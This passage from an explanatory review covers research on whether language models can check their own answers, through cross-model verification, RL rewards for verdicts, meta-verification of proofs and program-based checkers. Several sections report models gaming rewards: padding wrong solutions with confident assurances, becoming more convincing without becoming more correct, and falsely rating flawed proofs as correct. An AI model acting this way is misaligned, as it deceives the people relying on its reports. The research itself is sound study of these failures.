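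Lu and colleagues count some related models as different families. Their four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so some cross-family pairs share an ancestor. Base models and their post-trained versions also count as separate families. Both choices could make checking across families look less useful than it would be between unrelated models.

A different problem works in the opposite direction. A strong model that checks its own answers is checking a strong generator, while many of the generators it checks from other families are weaker. A given verifier adds less to a generator that is already accurate, so even an unbiased strong model would improve accuracy less by checking its own answers than by checking those of other models.

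Weak and strong models also make different kinds of errors. *Variation in Verification* found that weak generators more often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, and that verifiers reject those more easily. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own mistakes 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors. So strong models could accept their own wrong answers more often partly because the errors in them are harder to detect.

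Lu and colleagues looked more closely at whether verifiers favour answers like their own. For 12 of the smaller post-trained models, they converted every solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and measured how similar each pair of models' solutions were on the same problems. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, whether or not the two models came from the same family. Verifier gain also fell clearly as similarity rose across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend. A second measure of similarity, based on how probable the verifier found the generator's text, gave the same result across families but a very slight opposite trend within them.

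This analysis left out self-checking because it would have given only one data point per model. The analysis also can't show why similarity matters. Two models might write similar solutions because they make the same mistakes, in which case the verifier may accept a wrong answer because it would have reached that answer too, even if it has no preference for a familiar style.

The researchers compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with their base versions to see what post-training does. Solving accuracy rose by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, the post-trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves. They gained more from checking answers from other model families, especially Qwen3.

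Some tasks are easier to check than others, whichever model does the checking. Checking produced larger gains on Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME than on the other tasks. A model can check a finished Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits, which is easier than searching for a solution. Checking a matrix product is no easier than computing it if the model recomputes every entry. Checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as stating it, so a model that got the fact wrong will have trouble noticing the error. Self-checking produced only small gains, even on the tasks that are easy to check.

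### Has the trace used up the gain?

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from checking their answers again because they have already done so in the reasoning trace. They searched the models' answers to the test questions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait", "reconsider" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but in only 1–2% of outputs from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were also the two families that gained almost nothing from a second check.

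This is weak evidence. The four model families also differ in age, accuracy and training. The keyword list includes "mistake" and "that's not", which can appear where the model checks nothing, and a single match anywhere counts as a check. The list also misses checks that the model doesn't announce, like the ones Qwen made while playing Countdown. The researchers limited outputs to 8,192 tokens and discarded those without a final answer in the required format, which may have removed some of the longest traces, where reasoning models were struggling. No model in the study had more than 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest current models.

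The change in Qwen2.5 is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Post-training reduced its gain from self-checking and made it accept more of its own wrong answers, yet its outputs almost never contained a check. Checking within the trace therefore can't explain the smaller gain, unless the model checks without using any of the keywords. A cleaner test would compare what a second pass adds to the same model with its reasoning trace on and off.

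The rival explanation is that models are biased towards their own reasoning. Tsui's blind spot can't be responsible here, because every verifier was told that it was a teacher marking a student's answer. If there is a bias, it must come from the content of the answer rather than from who the verifier was told wrote it.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test in *Verification Mirage*. They had six vision-language models, which take images as well as text, answer questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, including its own, with each answer in a fresh conversation that didn't identify the model that wrote it. They used a statistical model to account for differences in how lenient verifiers were and how easy each generator's errors were to accept. This removes the main problem in Lu and colleagues' comparison, where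 strong models checked hard errors of their own and easier ones from others.

Every model was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the verifier had written the answer itself. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

But a preference for familiar answers doesn't seem to be the main cause. Jin and colleagues also hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. Some repetition is inevitable when a question has few possible answers, but the model evidently doesn't need to see its earlier answer to repeat it. When it checks that answer, it misreads the image in the same way, so the answer appears to match.

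All six models were small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the errors were mostly about what an image shows. The experiment shows that a model can be unusually bad at detecting its own errors even when long checking within its reasoning has not already achieved the gains available from checking its output. It does not establish that this is why Qwen3 gains so little in mathematics.

The two explanations fit together. Checks in the trace remove the errors that a model can find with the information available to it, and a second pass with the same information will usually repeat the errors that remain. In Han's terms, these wrong answers have a probability close to 1 of passing the check, so they limit the precision that checking can achieve. Repeated error is currently the better established of the two explanations.

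### What a second model adds

A different model should help if it makes different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared letting a generator choose among its own candidate answers with choosing by agreement among a panel of models from other families. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the generator, the panel did better on all seven benchmarks. Agreement was still informative when Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking formed the panel for a different generator, so the effect isn't limited to weak models. But a panel also provides several opinions where self-checking provides one, which may partly explain the improvement.

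*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares reviews by one model with reviews by two different models, keeping the number of reviews equal. Song planted 150 errors in 30 documents, which included code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. According to the logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written the documents. The reviewers were GPT-5.4, two Gemini models, and Claude Opus 4.6 in a new conversation. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

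This result doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 helped because it was different from the author model or because it was a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model, did no better than the author model reviewing on its own, so using a different model is not enough. The errors were also planted, so the experiment did not test whether the author model could find mistakes it had made naturally, which should be the hardest for it to catch. Song also notes that the records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output, and excluded one run of uncertain origin.

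### Giving the same model something new

Developers of the strongest models often have no better model to use as a checker, so they must keep the checking pass from repeating the original one.

Jin and colleagues got better results by giving the model a narrower question. First the model answers again without seeing the original answer. If the two answers differ, it identifies the smallest visible difference between them. For instance, one might place an abnormality in the left lung and the other in the right. In a fresh conversation, the model then reports which side the abnormality is on, without seeing either answer. The original answer stands only if this observation supports it. In a trial, the check overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. The check works only when the two answers differ, so it can't help when the model makes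 the same mistake twice.

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies similar principles to long office tasks, in which a model works through a folder of files to produce a report, spreadsheet or piece of code. The generator makes ten attempts. The same model then acts as verifier, with access to all ten, the source files, and tools for reading files and running calculations. It never sees the correct answers or the marking scheme.

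The checking has three parts, each in its own conversation. A disagreement resolver looks for points where the attempts differ and searches the files for evidence that decides between them. A consensus challenger tries to disprove the points on which all the attempts agree. An adjudicator reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and lists the corrections it needs.

In the paper's example, the task is to report a company's 2025 revenue from its final financial report. Two attempts give $100 million and a third gives $120 million, so a majority vote would choose $100 million. The resolver finds that the 100 million comes from a draft that the final report replaced, so 120 million is the correct number. The challenger finds that the amounts are in euros, so all three attempts gave the wrong currency.

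The researchers ran the system with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, each checking only its own work, on five benchmarks. These are the average scores:

| Method, always with the generator's own model | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checking | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Read all ten attempts and score them | 47.3 | 50.6 |
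| Choose an attempt with access to files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten attempts, as marked by the benchmark | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Both models ran with a high level of reasoning, so they could already check their work at length while generating. When the verifier only read the attempts and scored them, it added between 0.1 and 1.0 points, consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that plain self-checking adds little further improvement. Access to the files and tools added about 2 points. The VeriHarness procedure roughly doubled that gain, and the corrections added about 2 more points. The same model could therefore still improve the results beyond what its in-trace checking had achieved.

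The generator had the same kind of tools as the verifier and could have looked up the version history or the currency, but nothing prompted it to. A rival answer points to a particular fact in doubt, and a narrow assignment leaves the model free to check it.

The system also uses a library of human-written advice on what to check in each kind of document. Without the library, the averages were 51.3 and 53.8, still about 4 points above a single attempt. The resolver contributed more than the challenger. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 54.3 with only the resolver and 52.6 with only the challenger. Using one conversation for both jobs lowered the score by 0.8 points.

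Most of the benefit comes when the attempts disagree. On one benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, using VeriHarness to choose among ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.1 points over the average attempt where the answers differed, and 0.6 where all ten agreed. The attempts were still wrong on 34% of the points where all ten agreed. On disputed points, the most common answer was right only 47% of the time, but at least one attempt was right 74% of the time.

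The challenger never overturned a point that all ten attempts had right, but it left many shared errors uncorrected. In about 70% of these, it had checked a correct intermediate result, while the mistake was in a later step. Zhang, Han and colleagues also let Claude Opus 4.8 write its own checking advice after seeing how its work on practice tasks had been marked. In separate runs on two benchmarks, it wrote the same warning that a recalculation matching the other attempts doesn't confirm the answer.

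Choosing an attempt cost $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8, on top of the cost of the ten attempts. The corrections cost about three times as much as the choosing. The researchers left out checkers from other model families to keep a stronger model's knowledge from inflating the results. Their experiments show that a model can usefully check itself when it has rival answers and new evidence. They did not test whether an equally strong model from another family would do better with the same files and tools.

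## Training a model to check its own work

Developers can also train a model to check its work better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually scores only the final answer, so a model gets no reward for recognizing that its answer is wrong. But developers can use the same rule that scores the answers to score the model's judgments of whether its answers are correct.

### Rewarding the verdict

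Suppose a model answers 10 to the divisor problem. The training software compares this with the reference answer, 12, and labels it wrong. It then gives the model a new prompt that contains the problem and the model's own solution, and asks whether the solution is correct. If c is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, and v is the model's verdict on the same scale, the reward is:

r = 1 if v = c, otherwise 0

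In this case, the verdict "incorrect" receives a reward of 1 and "correct" receives 0. The model checks its answer in a second pass, but the same weights produce both answers and verdicts, so training the model on one can change the other.

A model that solves 80% of the problems can earn 80% of this reward by accepting every answer. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues avoid this by balancing the examples. In each round, the current model writes eight answers to each of 128 problems, and a rule labels all 1,024 as right or wrong. The software discards malformed answers, very long ones and those without a single final result. It also drops any problem that the model got wrong all eight times, since the model would probably learn little from judging those attempts. From the rest, it picks 128 answers spread over many problems, half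 of them right and half wrong, so accepting every answer earns only half the reward.

The answers always come from the current version of the model, so the mistakes it learns to judge are ones it still makes.

### Training only to verify

Chen and colleagues trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models, rewarding one version only for correct answers and the other only for correct verdicts. They then had both versions solve problems from six mathematics benchmarks.

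| Model size | Trained to solve: accuracy | Tokens per answer | Trained to verify: accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 |

The models that had only practised judging solved about as many problems as the others, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens. Results on individual benchmarks varied more than the averages. The 7-billion-parameter verifier scored higher on MATH-500 (74.7% compared with 70.9%) but lower on AIME 2025 (11.7% compared with 18.1%).

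Matching the models trained to solve may be a low standard, because training to solve may not have improved scores on MATH-500 at all. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, measured the original 3- and 7-billion-parameter models at 61.0% and 73.8% on that benchmark. Chen and colleagues got 59.6% and 70.9% after training them to solve, though the comparison is rough because the two teams sampled answers differently. The models trained to verify scored 65.6% and 74.7%, slightly above the originals.

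Training the models to solve problems did little to improve their verification, except in the largest model. Chen and colleagues asked the models to judge solutions written by a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. The smallest model judged correctly 45.6% of the time originally, 46.0% after training to solve and 62.3% after training to verify. The middle model's figures were 59.8%, 55.2% and 65.7%. Training to solve raised the largest model's accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as far as training to verify did (69.5%).

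A likely reason is that a reward for final answers doesn't depend on whether the model judges solutions correctly. The model can learn to reach 12 more often without learning to recognise that a solution reaching 10 is wrong, and the reward doesn't discourage it from accepting both. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) similarly found that as reinforcement learning improved models' answers, their judgments of bare final answers improved too, but their judgments of full reasoning could get worse.

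Chen and colleagues suggest that learning to verify improves solving because the model gets better at noticing when its reasoning has gone wrong, so it checks when it needs to and skips pointless checks. To test this, they collected reasoning traces from the original 7-billion-parameter model on 1,545 problems. GPT-4.1 rewrote the traces as partial solutions of varying length and inserted mistakes. Each model then had to continue from the faulty text. The model trained to verify reached the right answer much more often than the original model did, and the model trained to solve only slightly more often.

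Verification training seems to improve checking inside the trace, although planted errors may be easier to find than a model's own. It may also work by training the model to solve problems. A good way to judge whether 252 has ten even divisors is to count them, so rewarding the right verdict strengthens correct counting. The experiments don't show whether the gains come from better checking or better solving. The shorter answers are also ambiguous, because training that never rewards writing solutions does less to encourage long ones.

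The trained verdicts also helped somewhat in choosing final answers. The researchers drew 32 answers per problem from the smallest model and added its verdicts to a majority vote. Adding the verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.4 on OlympiadBench for the version trained to verify, but lowered it by 1.2 points on MATH-500 for the version trained to solve. The largest reported gain, from 3.3% to 6.7% on AIME 2025, is one more problem out of 30.

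Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best overall result, with average accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes. For the middle size, though, training only to verify did just as well. Both approaches need extra computation because the model has to write solutions before it can judge them.

### Solving and checking in the same update

Two methods from 2025 combined the rewards for solving and checking in every training step. In RISE, the method from *Trust, But Verify*, the model solves a batch of problems, critiques a sample of its own solutions and predicts the score the marking rule would give each one. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar scheme. *FABSVer* (2026) notes that RISE asks for the check in a standalone prompt, whereas Zhang, Xu and colleagues ask for it as a second turn in the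 same conversation.

RISE greatly increased the share of correct verdicts compared with training only to solve problems, but it raised solving accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. The verdict figures should also be compared with the accuracy of a verifier that always gives the same verdict. Its accuracy equals the model's solving accuracy if it accepts every solution, and 100% minus that figure if it rejects every solution. The baselines below are approximate, calculated from the solving accuracies that Liu, Liang and colleagues report.

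| Model size | Trained only to solve: right verdicts | Score for accepting everything | RISE: right verdicts | Score for rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 26.8% | 24.0% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3 billion | 35.8% | 32.5% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7 billion | 46.6% | 41.7% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

The models trained only to solve problems apparently accepted nearly every answer. The smallest RISE model did no better than a verifier that rejects every answer, so much of its improvement could come from switching from accepting by default to rejecting by default. The two larger models clearly learned more than to reject by default.

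RISE may also have improved checks inside the trace. One problem was to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only to solve answered 222, then verified that it was divisible by 2 and 3 but did not test divisibility by 5. The RISE model answered 2220 and checked both the final zero and the sum of the digits. The source of the training solutions also mattered. When Liu, Liang and colleagues used a fixed set from an earlier run, the model solved problems about as accurately, but its verdicts were much less accurate.

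Zhang, Xu and colleagues weighted the reward to offset the imbalance between correct and incorrect answers, so that a verifier gains nothing by always giving the same verdict. If a model makes G attempts at a problem, of which G_c are correct and G_i incorrect, accepting a correct answer earns 2G_i/G and rejecting an incorrect one earns 2G_c/G. With six correct answers out of eight, each correct acceptance earns 0.5 and each correct rejection earns 1.5. Accepting or rejecting all eight answers then averages 0.375 per answer, while perfect verdicts average 0.75.

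After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model judged 87.2% of its own MATH-500 solutions correctly, up from 73.2% for the base model. Accepting every solution would have been right about 84% of the time. A better test is whether the verdicts help choose among answers, because a verifier that gives every answer the same score can't change a vote. With 16 answers per problem from the team's 1.5-billion-parameter model, weighting the votes by the model's own scores raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 52.0% to 57.7%. Using a separate 8-billion-parameter scoring model to pick the best answer gave only 46.3%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues think reinforcement learning had made the answers unlike those the scoring model was trained to judge.

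On MATH-500, the scores raised the same model's accuracy from 91.0% to 93.6%, but the gain disappeared when the researchers gave the scores ten times as much weight. Each check used 24% to 35% as many tokens as a solution.

### A verifier for proofs

These methods rely on a rule that can mark the answer. A proof has no final number to check, and even a right number can come from wrong reasoning. Formal proof checkers can verify proofs written in a formal language, but not those written in ordinary mathematical prose. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule with a trained verifier.

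The team, at DeepSeek-AI, collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise solutions. Mathematicians then scored a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier learned to read a proof, list its flaws and give a score. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the reward is:

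R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

The software multiplies this by a format reward, which is 0 if the verifier doesn't lay out its response as instructed.

This leaves a loophole because the reward depends on the score but not the reasons for it. For example, a proof might conclude that 252 has ten even divisors, with "2 × 3 = 5" as its only error. A verifier could wrongly object that 252 isn't divisible by 7, score the proof 0 and still receive the full reward, even though 252 = 7 × 36. That feedback would direct anyone repairing the proof to the wrong step.

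To close the loophole, the team introduced meta-verification, a check on the check. Experts scored the verifier's analyses according to whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. The team trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings, and multiplied its own rating into the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

An analysis with a meta-verification rating of 0 now earns nothing, however accurate its score. Meta-verification is easier than verification because the flaws to check are already listed. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and their scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced those ratings, so some of the rise may come from analyses that match what it tends to rate highly rather than from better analyses. The final verifier was trained on both verification and meta-verification and can do either.

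Models still often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 model-written proofs in undergraduate and doctoral-level mathematics. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when a rejection counted only if the model's analysis agreed with the experts'. Across 11 models, this stricter standard lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

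Kong and colleagues also used meta-verification to train a verifier. DeepSeek-AI's meta-verifier had to judge whether a reported flaw was real, but theirs was given the expert's annotation for each proof, so it only had to compare two analyses. It matched human assessments 96.7% of the time.

### Paying the generator to admit mistakes

Shao and colleagues then trained a generator to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to call its proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator could repair proofs when it got outside feedback, so it wasn't simply unable to understand the mistakes.

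The team doesn't say how often this happened or test the cause. One possible explanation is that only the proof had earned a reward, so the generator lost nothing by falsely claiming that its proof was correct. It is less likely that the generator generally lacked skill in judging proofs, because the team's training procedure starts each generator from a copy of the verifier's weights. The tasks also differ, since the separate verifier reads a finished proof in a new prompt, while the generator assesses its proof with its own work still in the context. Tsui found that models correct fewer errors in their own responses than in a user's message.

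Shao and colleagues changed the reward so that the assessment counted too. The generator now writes a proof, Y, and a self-analysis, Z, that ends in a score, s′. The separate verifier gives the proof its own score, s, and rates the quality of the self-analysis:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y = s

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta(Z)

In the following cases the format is correct and the verifier judges accurately. An accurate self-analysis also gets a rating of 1.

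| Proof | Generator's assessment | From the proof | From the assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Worthless, with the real flaws identified | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Right | Worthless | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Right | Perfect, with sound reasons | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1 |

If the generator can't fix a flawed proof, it gets a higher reward by admitting the flaws. But deliberately writing a flawed proof and admitting its flaws gets a lower reward than writing a correct one. A proof that scores 0.5 can receive at most 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62, which is less than any correct proof receives. The generator therefore does best by finding and fixing as many flaws as possible in its reasoning trace before giving a final proof, and the prompt includes an instruction to do this.

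However, this reward can favor calling a proof perfect even when the generator is far from certain. Suppose a finished proof is either right, with probability q, or worthless, and an assessment with the right score always gets a full quality rating. The average reward for the assessment is then 0.24q if it calls the proof perfect and 0.24(1 − q) if it calls the proof worthless, so "perfect" has the higher average reward whenever q is above one half. A generator that followed this incentive would give full marks to a proof with a 60% chance of being right, so its self-assigned score of 1 shouldn't be read as near-certainty.

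The generator's self-check also depends on the external verifier, which determines every part of the reward except the format. The verifier scores the proof, sets the target for the generator's self-assigned score and rates its self-analysis. If the verifier wrongly accepts a flawed proof, the generator can earn 1 by calling that proof perfect but only 0.76 by correctly calling it worthless. Training would then discourage the generator from seeing errors that the verifier misses, so the generator could learn the verifier's mistakes.

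As the generator improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, so the verifier needs new labelled examples. People first labelled these with help from the verifier's analyses, but the team later automated the process. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and meta-verification tests every analysis that reports a flaw. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score pass this test, the proof gets that score. If no valid flaw is found, the proof gets a score of 1. The software discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

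This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figures. Its weakness is that if every analysis misses a flaw in a proof, the procedure labels the proof as perfect and trains the next verifier to accept it.

### Sixty-four checks for each proof

The finished model still benefits from separate checks. Each attempt is limited to 128,000 tokens, so on hard problems the model may find a flaw in its proof but have no room left to fix it. In sequential refinement, software puts the proof and the self-analysis into a new prompt and asks for a better version. The process repeats until the model gives its proof a perfect score or has made eight attempts.

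Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 32 runs per problem. The final proofs improved on average as they allowed more attempts. Choosing the proof with the highest self-assigned score for each problem gave much better results than the average run, so the scores helped separate good proofs from bad ones. But the team graded these proofs with its own verifier, and they had trained the generator to satisfy that verifier.

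For the contests themselves, the team used a much larger search, and the same model did all the writing and checking:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of a problem and analyses each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 analyses.
2. The software keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight analyses, giving priority to those that report flaws.
3. The model writes a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs, and these join the pool.
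4. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 of its checks, or after 16 rounds.

Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth. Both results reached the gold-medal standard. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it solved 11 of 12 problems and made minor errors on the other. It scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human.

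If each check had an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, a flawed proof would have about a 0.1% chance of passing all 64. Repeated checks wouldn't help with a flaw that every check tended to miss, but the contest results suggest such cases were rare. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real flaws in its work. That is good evidence from human graders, but it covers only 24 problems. The team didn't test whether another model would have made a better checker.

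### Training without an outside signal

DeepSeek-AI could stop using human labels late in training because earlier labels had already produced a capable verifier. A model that starts with only its own judgment has a harder time. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve hard mathematics problems, then criticise and revise its solutions for up to 20 rounds. The scores it gave itself kept rising, but its accuracy soon levelled off.

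In one problem, a sequence begins 1, 2, 3, …, 2020, and every later term is the average of the previous 2,020. The task is to find the whole-number part of the limit. The model averaged the first 2,020 terms and answered 1010, and its untrained check accepted this. The correct answer is 1347, because later terms in the starting list enter more of the averages that follow. Some of the untrained criticism was incoherent. On another problem, for example, it labelled a solution incorrect but ended by declaring the answer correct.

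A reward for right verdicts helped only slightly in this loop. Such a reward indicates to the verifier that 1010 is wrong, but not where the reasoning failed, and the generator needs that location to fix the reasoning. Wu and Raghunathan also used GPT-5.2 to grade the criticism, as a stand-in for DeepSeek-AI's meta-verifier, and saw little effect. GPT-5.2 had no special training for the task, so this isn't a fair test of meta-verification.

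One method uses the fact that a model can find mistakes more easily when it has a correct solution for comparison. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives the problem, the attempt and a reference solution. Another copy, the student, receives only the problem and the attempt. The student writes verdicts and feedback, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The student also receives a reward for correct verdicts. After training, it can check attempts without reference solutions.

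On problems that Qwen3-8B had originally solved less than a fifth of the time, final accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. The difference was larger on science questions that the model had failed on every initial attempt, where accuracy was 1.5% with no verifier, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21.0% with a trained one.

Wu and Raghunathan ran the loop with verdicts that were always correct, to measure the value of the feedback separately. Adding the untrained model's feedback raised accuracy on the easier group of mathematics problems by 5.2 percentage points, and replacing it with the trained model's feedback raised accuracy by another 3.2 points.

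They then trained a generator inside the loop, using the trained verifier's feedback and a reward for a correct final answer. Its first attempts also improved, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the same group, although ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping. Most of this improvement didn't require reference solutions. Across both difficulty groups, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the generator trained on its own feedback, and to 31.2% with the trained verifier's feedback. But both generators also received the final-answer reward, so neither learned from its own judgment alone.

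Two other experiments used the model's judgment as the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy first improved, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill wrong solutions with assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented this drop in accuracy.

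Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K against their own verdicts, with written reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A panel that required agreement from Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

A judge told to recompute the problem still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before giving a verdict, the rate fell to 1.2%, even though it could see the other answer. Zhou then used this kind of judge as the training reward, and it accepted no wrong answers throughout training. Such a judge could replace an outside signal on problems it can solve itself. On harder problems, it may make the same mistake as the generator and accept the wrong answer.

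## Programs, tests and proof checkers

Unlike a language-model judge, a program that checks answers doesn't depend on a model's ability to solve the problem. It runs the same calculation no matter who wrote the answer or how confident the wording is. But a wrong answer can pass if whoever wrote the check tested the wrong thing or left something out.

### Checking an answer against rules

A constraint checker tests a proposed answer against the rules of the problem. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used constraint checkers for several kinds of puzzle. In the Game of 24, the player combines four given numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The checker evaluates the proposed expression with SymPy, a mathematics library, and compares the result with 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network with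 a limited number of colours so that no two linked points match. The checker compares the colours at the two ends of each link.

The third task, Blocksworld, is to plan a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. A program called VAL follows the plan from the starting position, checking that the rules allow each move as it comes and that the final arrangement meets the goal.

An answer that passes obeys every rule the program tests, but the program may not test every rule in the puzzle. The paper describes the Game of 24 check as simplifying the expression and seeing whether it equals 24. A checker that did only this would accept 12 + 12 for any four numbers. A checker that only tested whether the two ends of each link had different colours would accept a colouring with too many colours. An extra line or two of code would fix either checker, but someone would first have to notice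 the gap.

### GPT-4 and the checking programs

Stechly and colleagues used these programs to test how much the benefit of a generate-and-check loop depends on the verifier. They gave 100 problems of each kind to GPT-4. A second call to GPT-4 judged each answer. If it rejected the answer, GPT-4 tried again with all its earlier attempts and the criticism in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the programs as verifiers. They also tried giving no feedback and asking GPT-4 the same question repeatedly until the program accepted an answer.

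A fourth set of problems, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same structure as Blocksworld but uses unrelated words for the moves and conditions, so a model can't rely on what it has read about stacking blocks.

| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 as verifier | Program, verdict only | Program, first error shown | Same question up to 15 times, program as verifier | Same question up to 25 times, program as verifier |
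|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

The programs were better verifiers than GPT-4 on all four sets. When GPT-4 checked its own answers, its score fell on three sets and rose on Blocksworld.

The researchers also measured GPT-4's error rates as a verifier on larger sets of proposed answers. In graph colouring, it rejected 95.8% of the correct colourings and accepted 6.5% of the wrong ones. Wrong colourings were therefore slightly more likely to pass than correct ones, so filtering answers with this verifier would lower the share that are correct. In Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected 97% of the correct plans.

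The Game of 24 result is more surprising, because GPT-4 judged those answers fairly well. It rejected 20.7% of correct expressions and accepted 10.4% of wrong ones, yet the loop solved only 3% of the puzzles. One likely reason is that GPT-4 seldom found a solution, so on most puzzles it had to check many wrong answers in a row. If it has an independent 10.4% chance of accepting each wrong answer, it has about an 81% chance of accepting at least one out of 15. A sound verifier accepts no wrong answers, however many attempts the generator makes.

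Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters as long as the verifier is sound. Their results support this for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, where asking the same question again worked as well as any criticism. In Blocksworld, though, showing GPT-4 the first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 60% when it was told only whether the plan was correct and 68% when the question was repeated. Knowing which move had failed evidently helped it repair the plan. Repetition alone did not explain the gains, because choosing the most common of 15 answers without a verifier scored about the same as a single answer.

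### What reasoning models changed

These experiments used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was not trained to write long reasoning traces. Cai and colleagues caution that findings like these concern particular models, prompts and tasks, and don't show that language models in general can't correct themselves.

The Game of 24 is similar to Countdown, but its target is always 24. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, and it learned to run the same kind of loop inside its trace that Stechly and colleagues had to build around GPT-4.

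A checking program adds less on puzzles that the model now solves, but a pass still shows that the answer follows the rules. In a graph-colouring puzzle, a reasoning model may skip a link or misremember a colour before writing that no two linked points share a colour, while the program compares every linked pair. This check needs only a short loop and almost no computing time, so there is little reason to leave it out when the rules are easy to write down.

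### Tests cover the cases they contain

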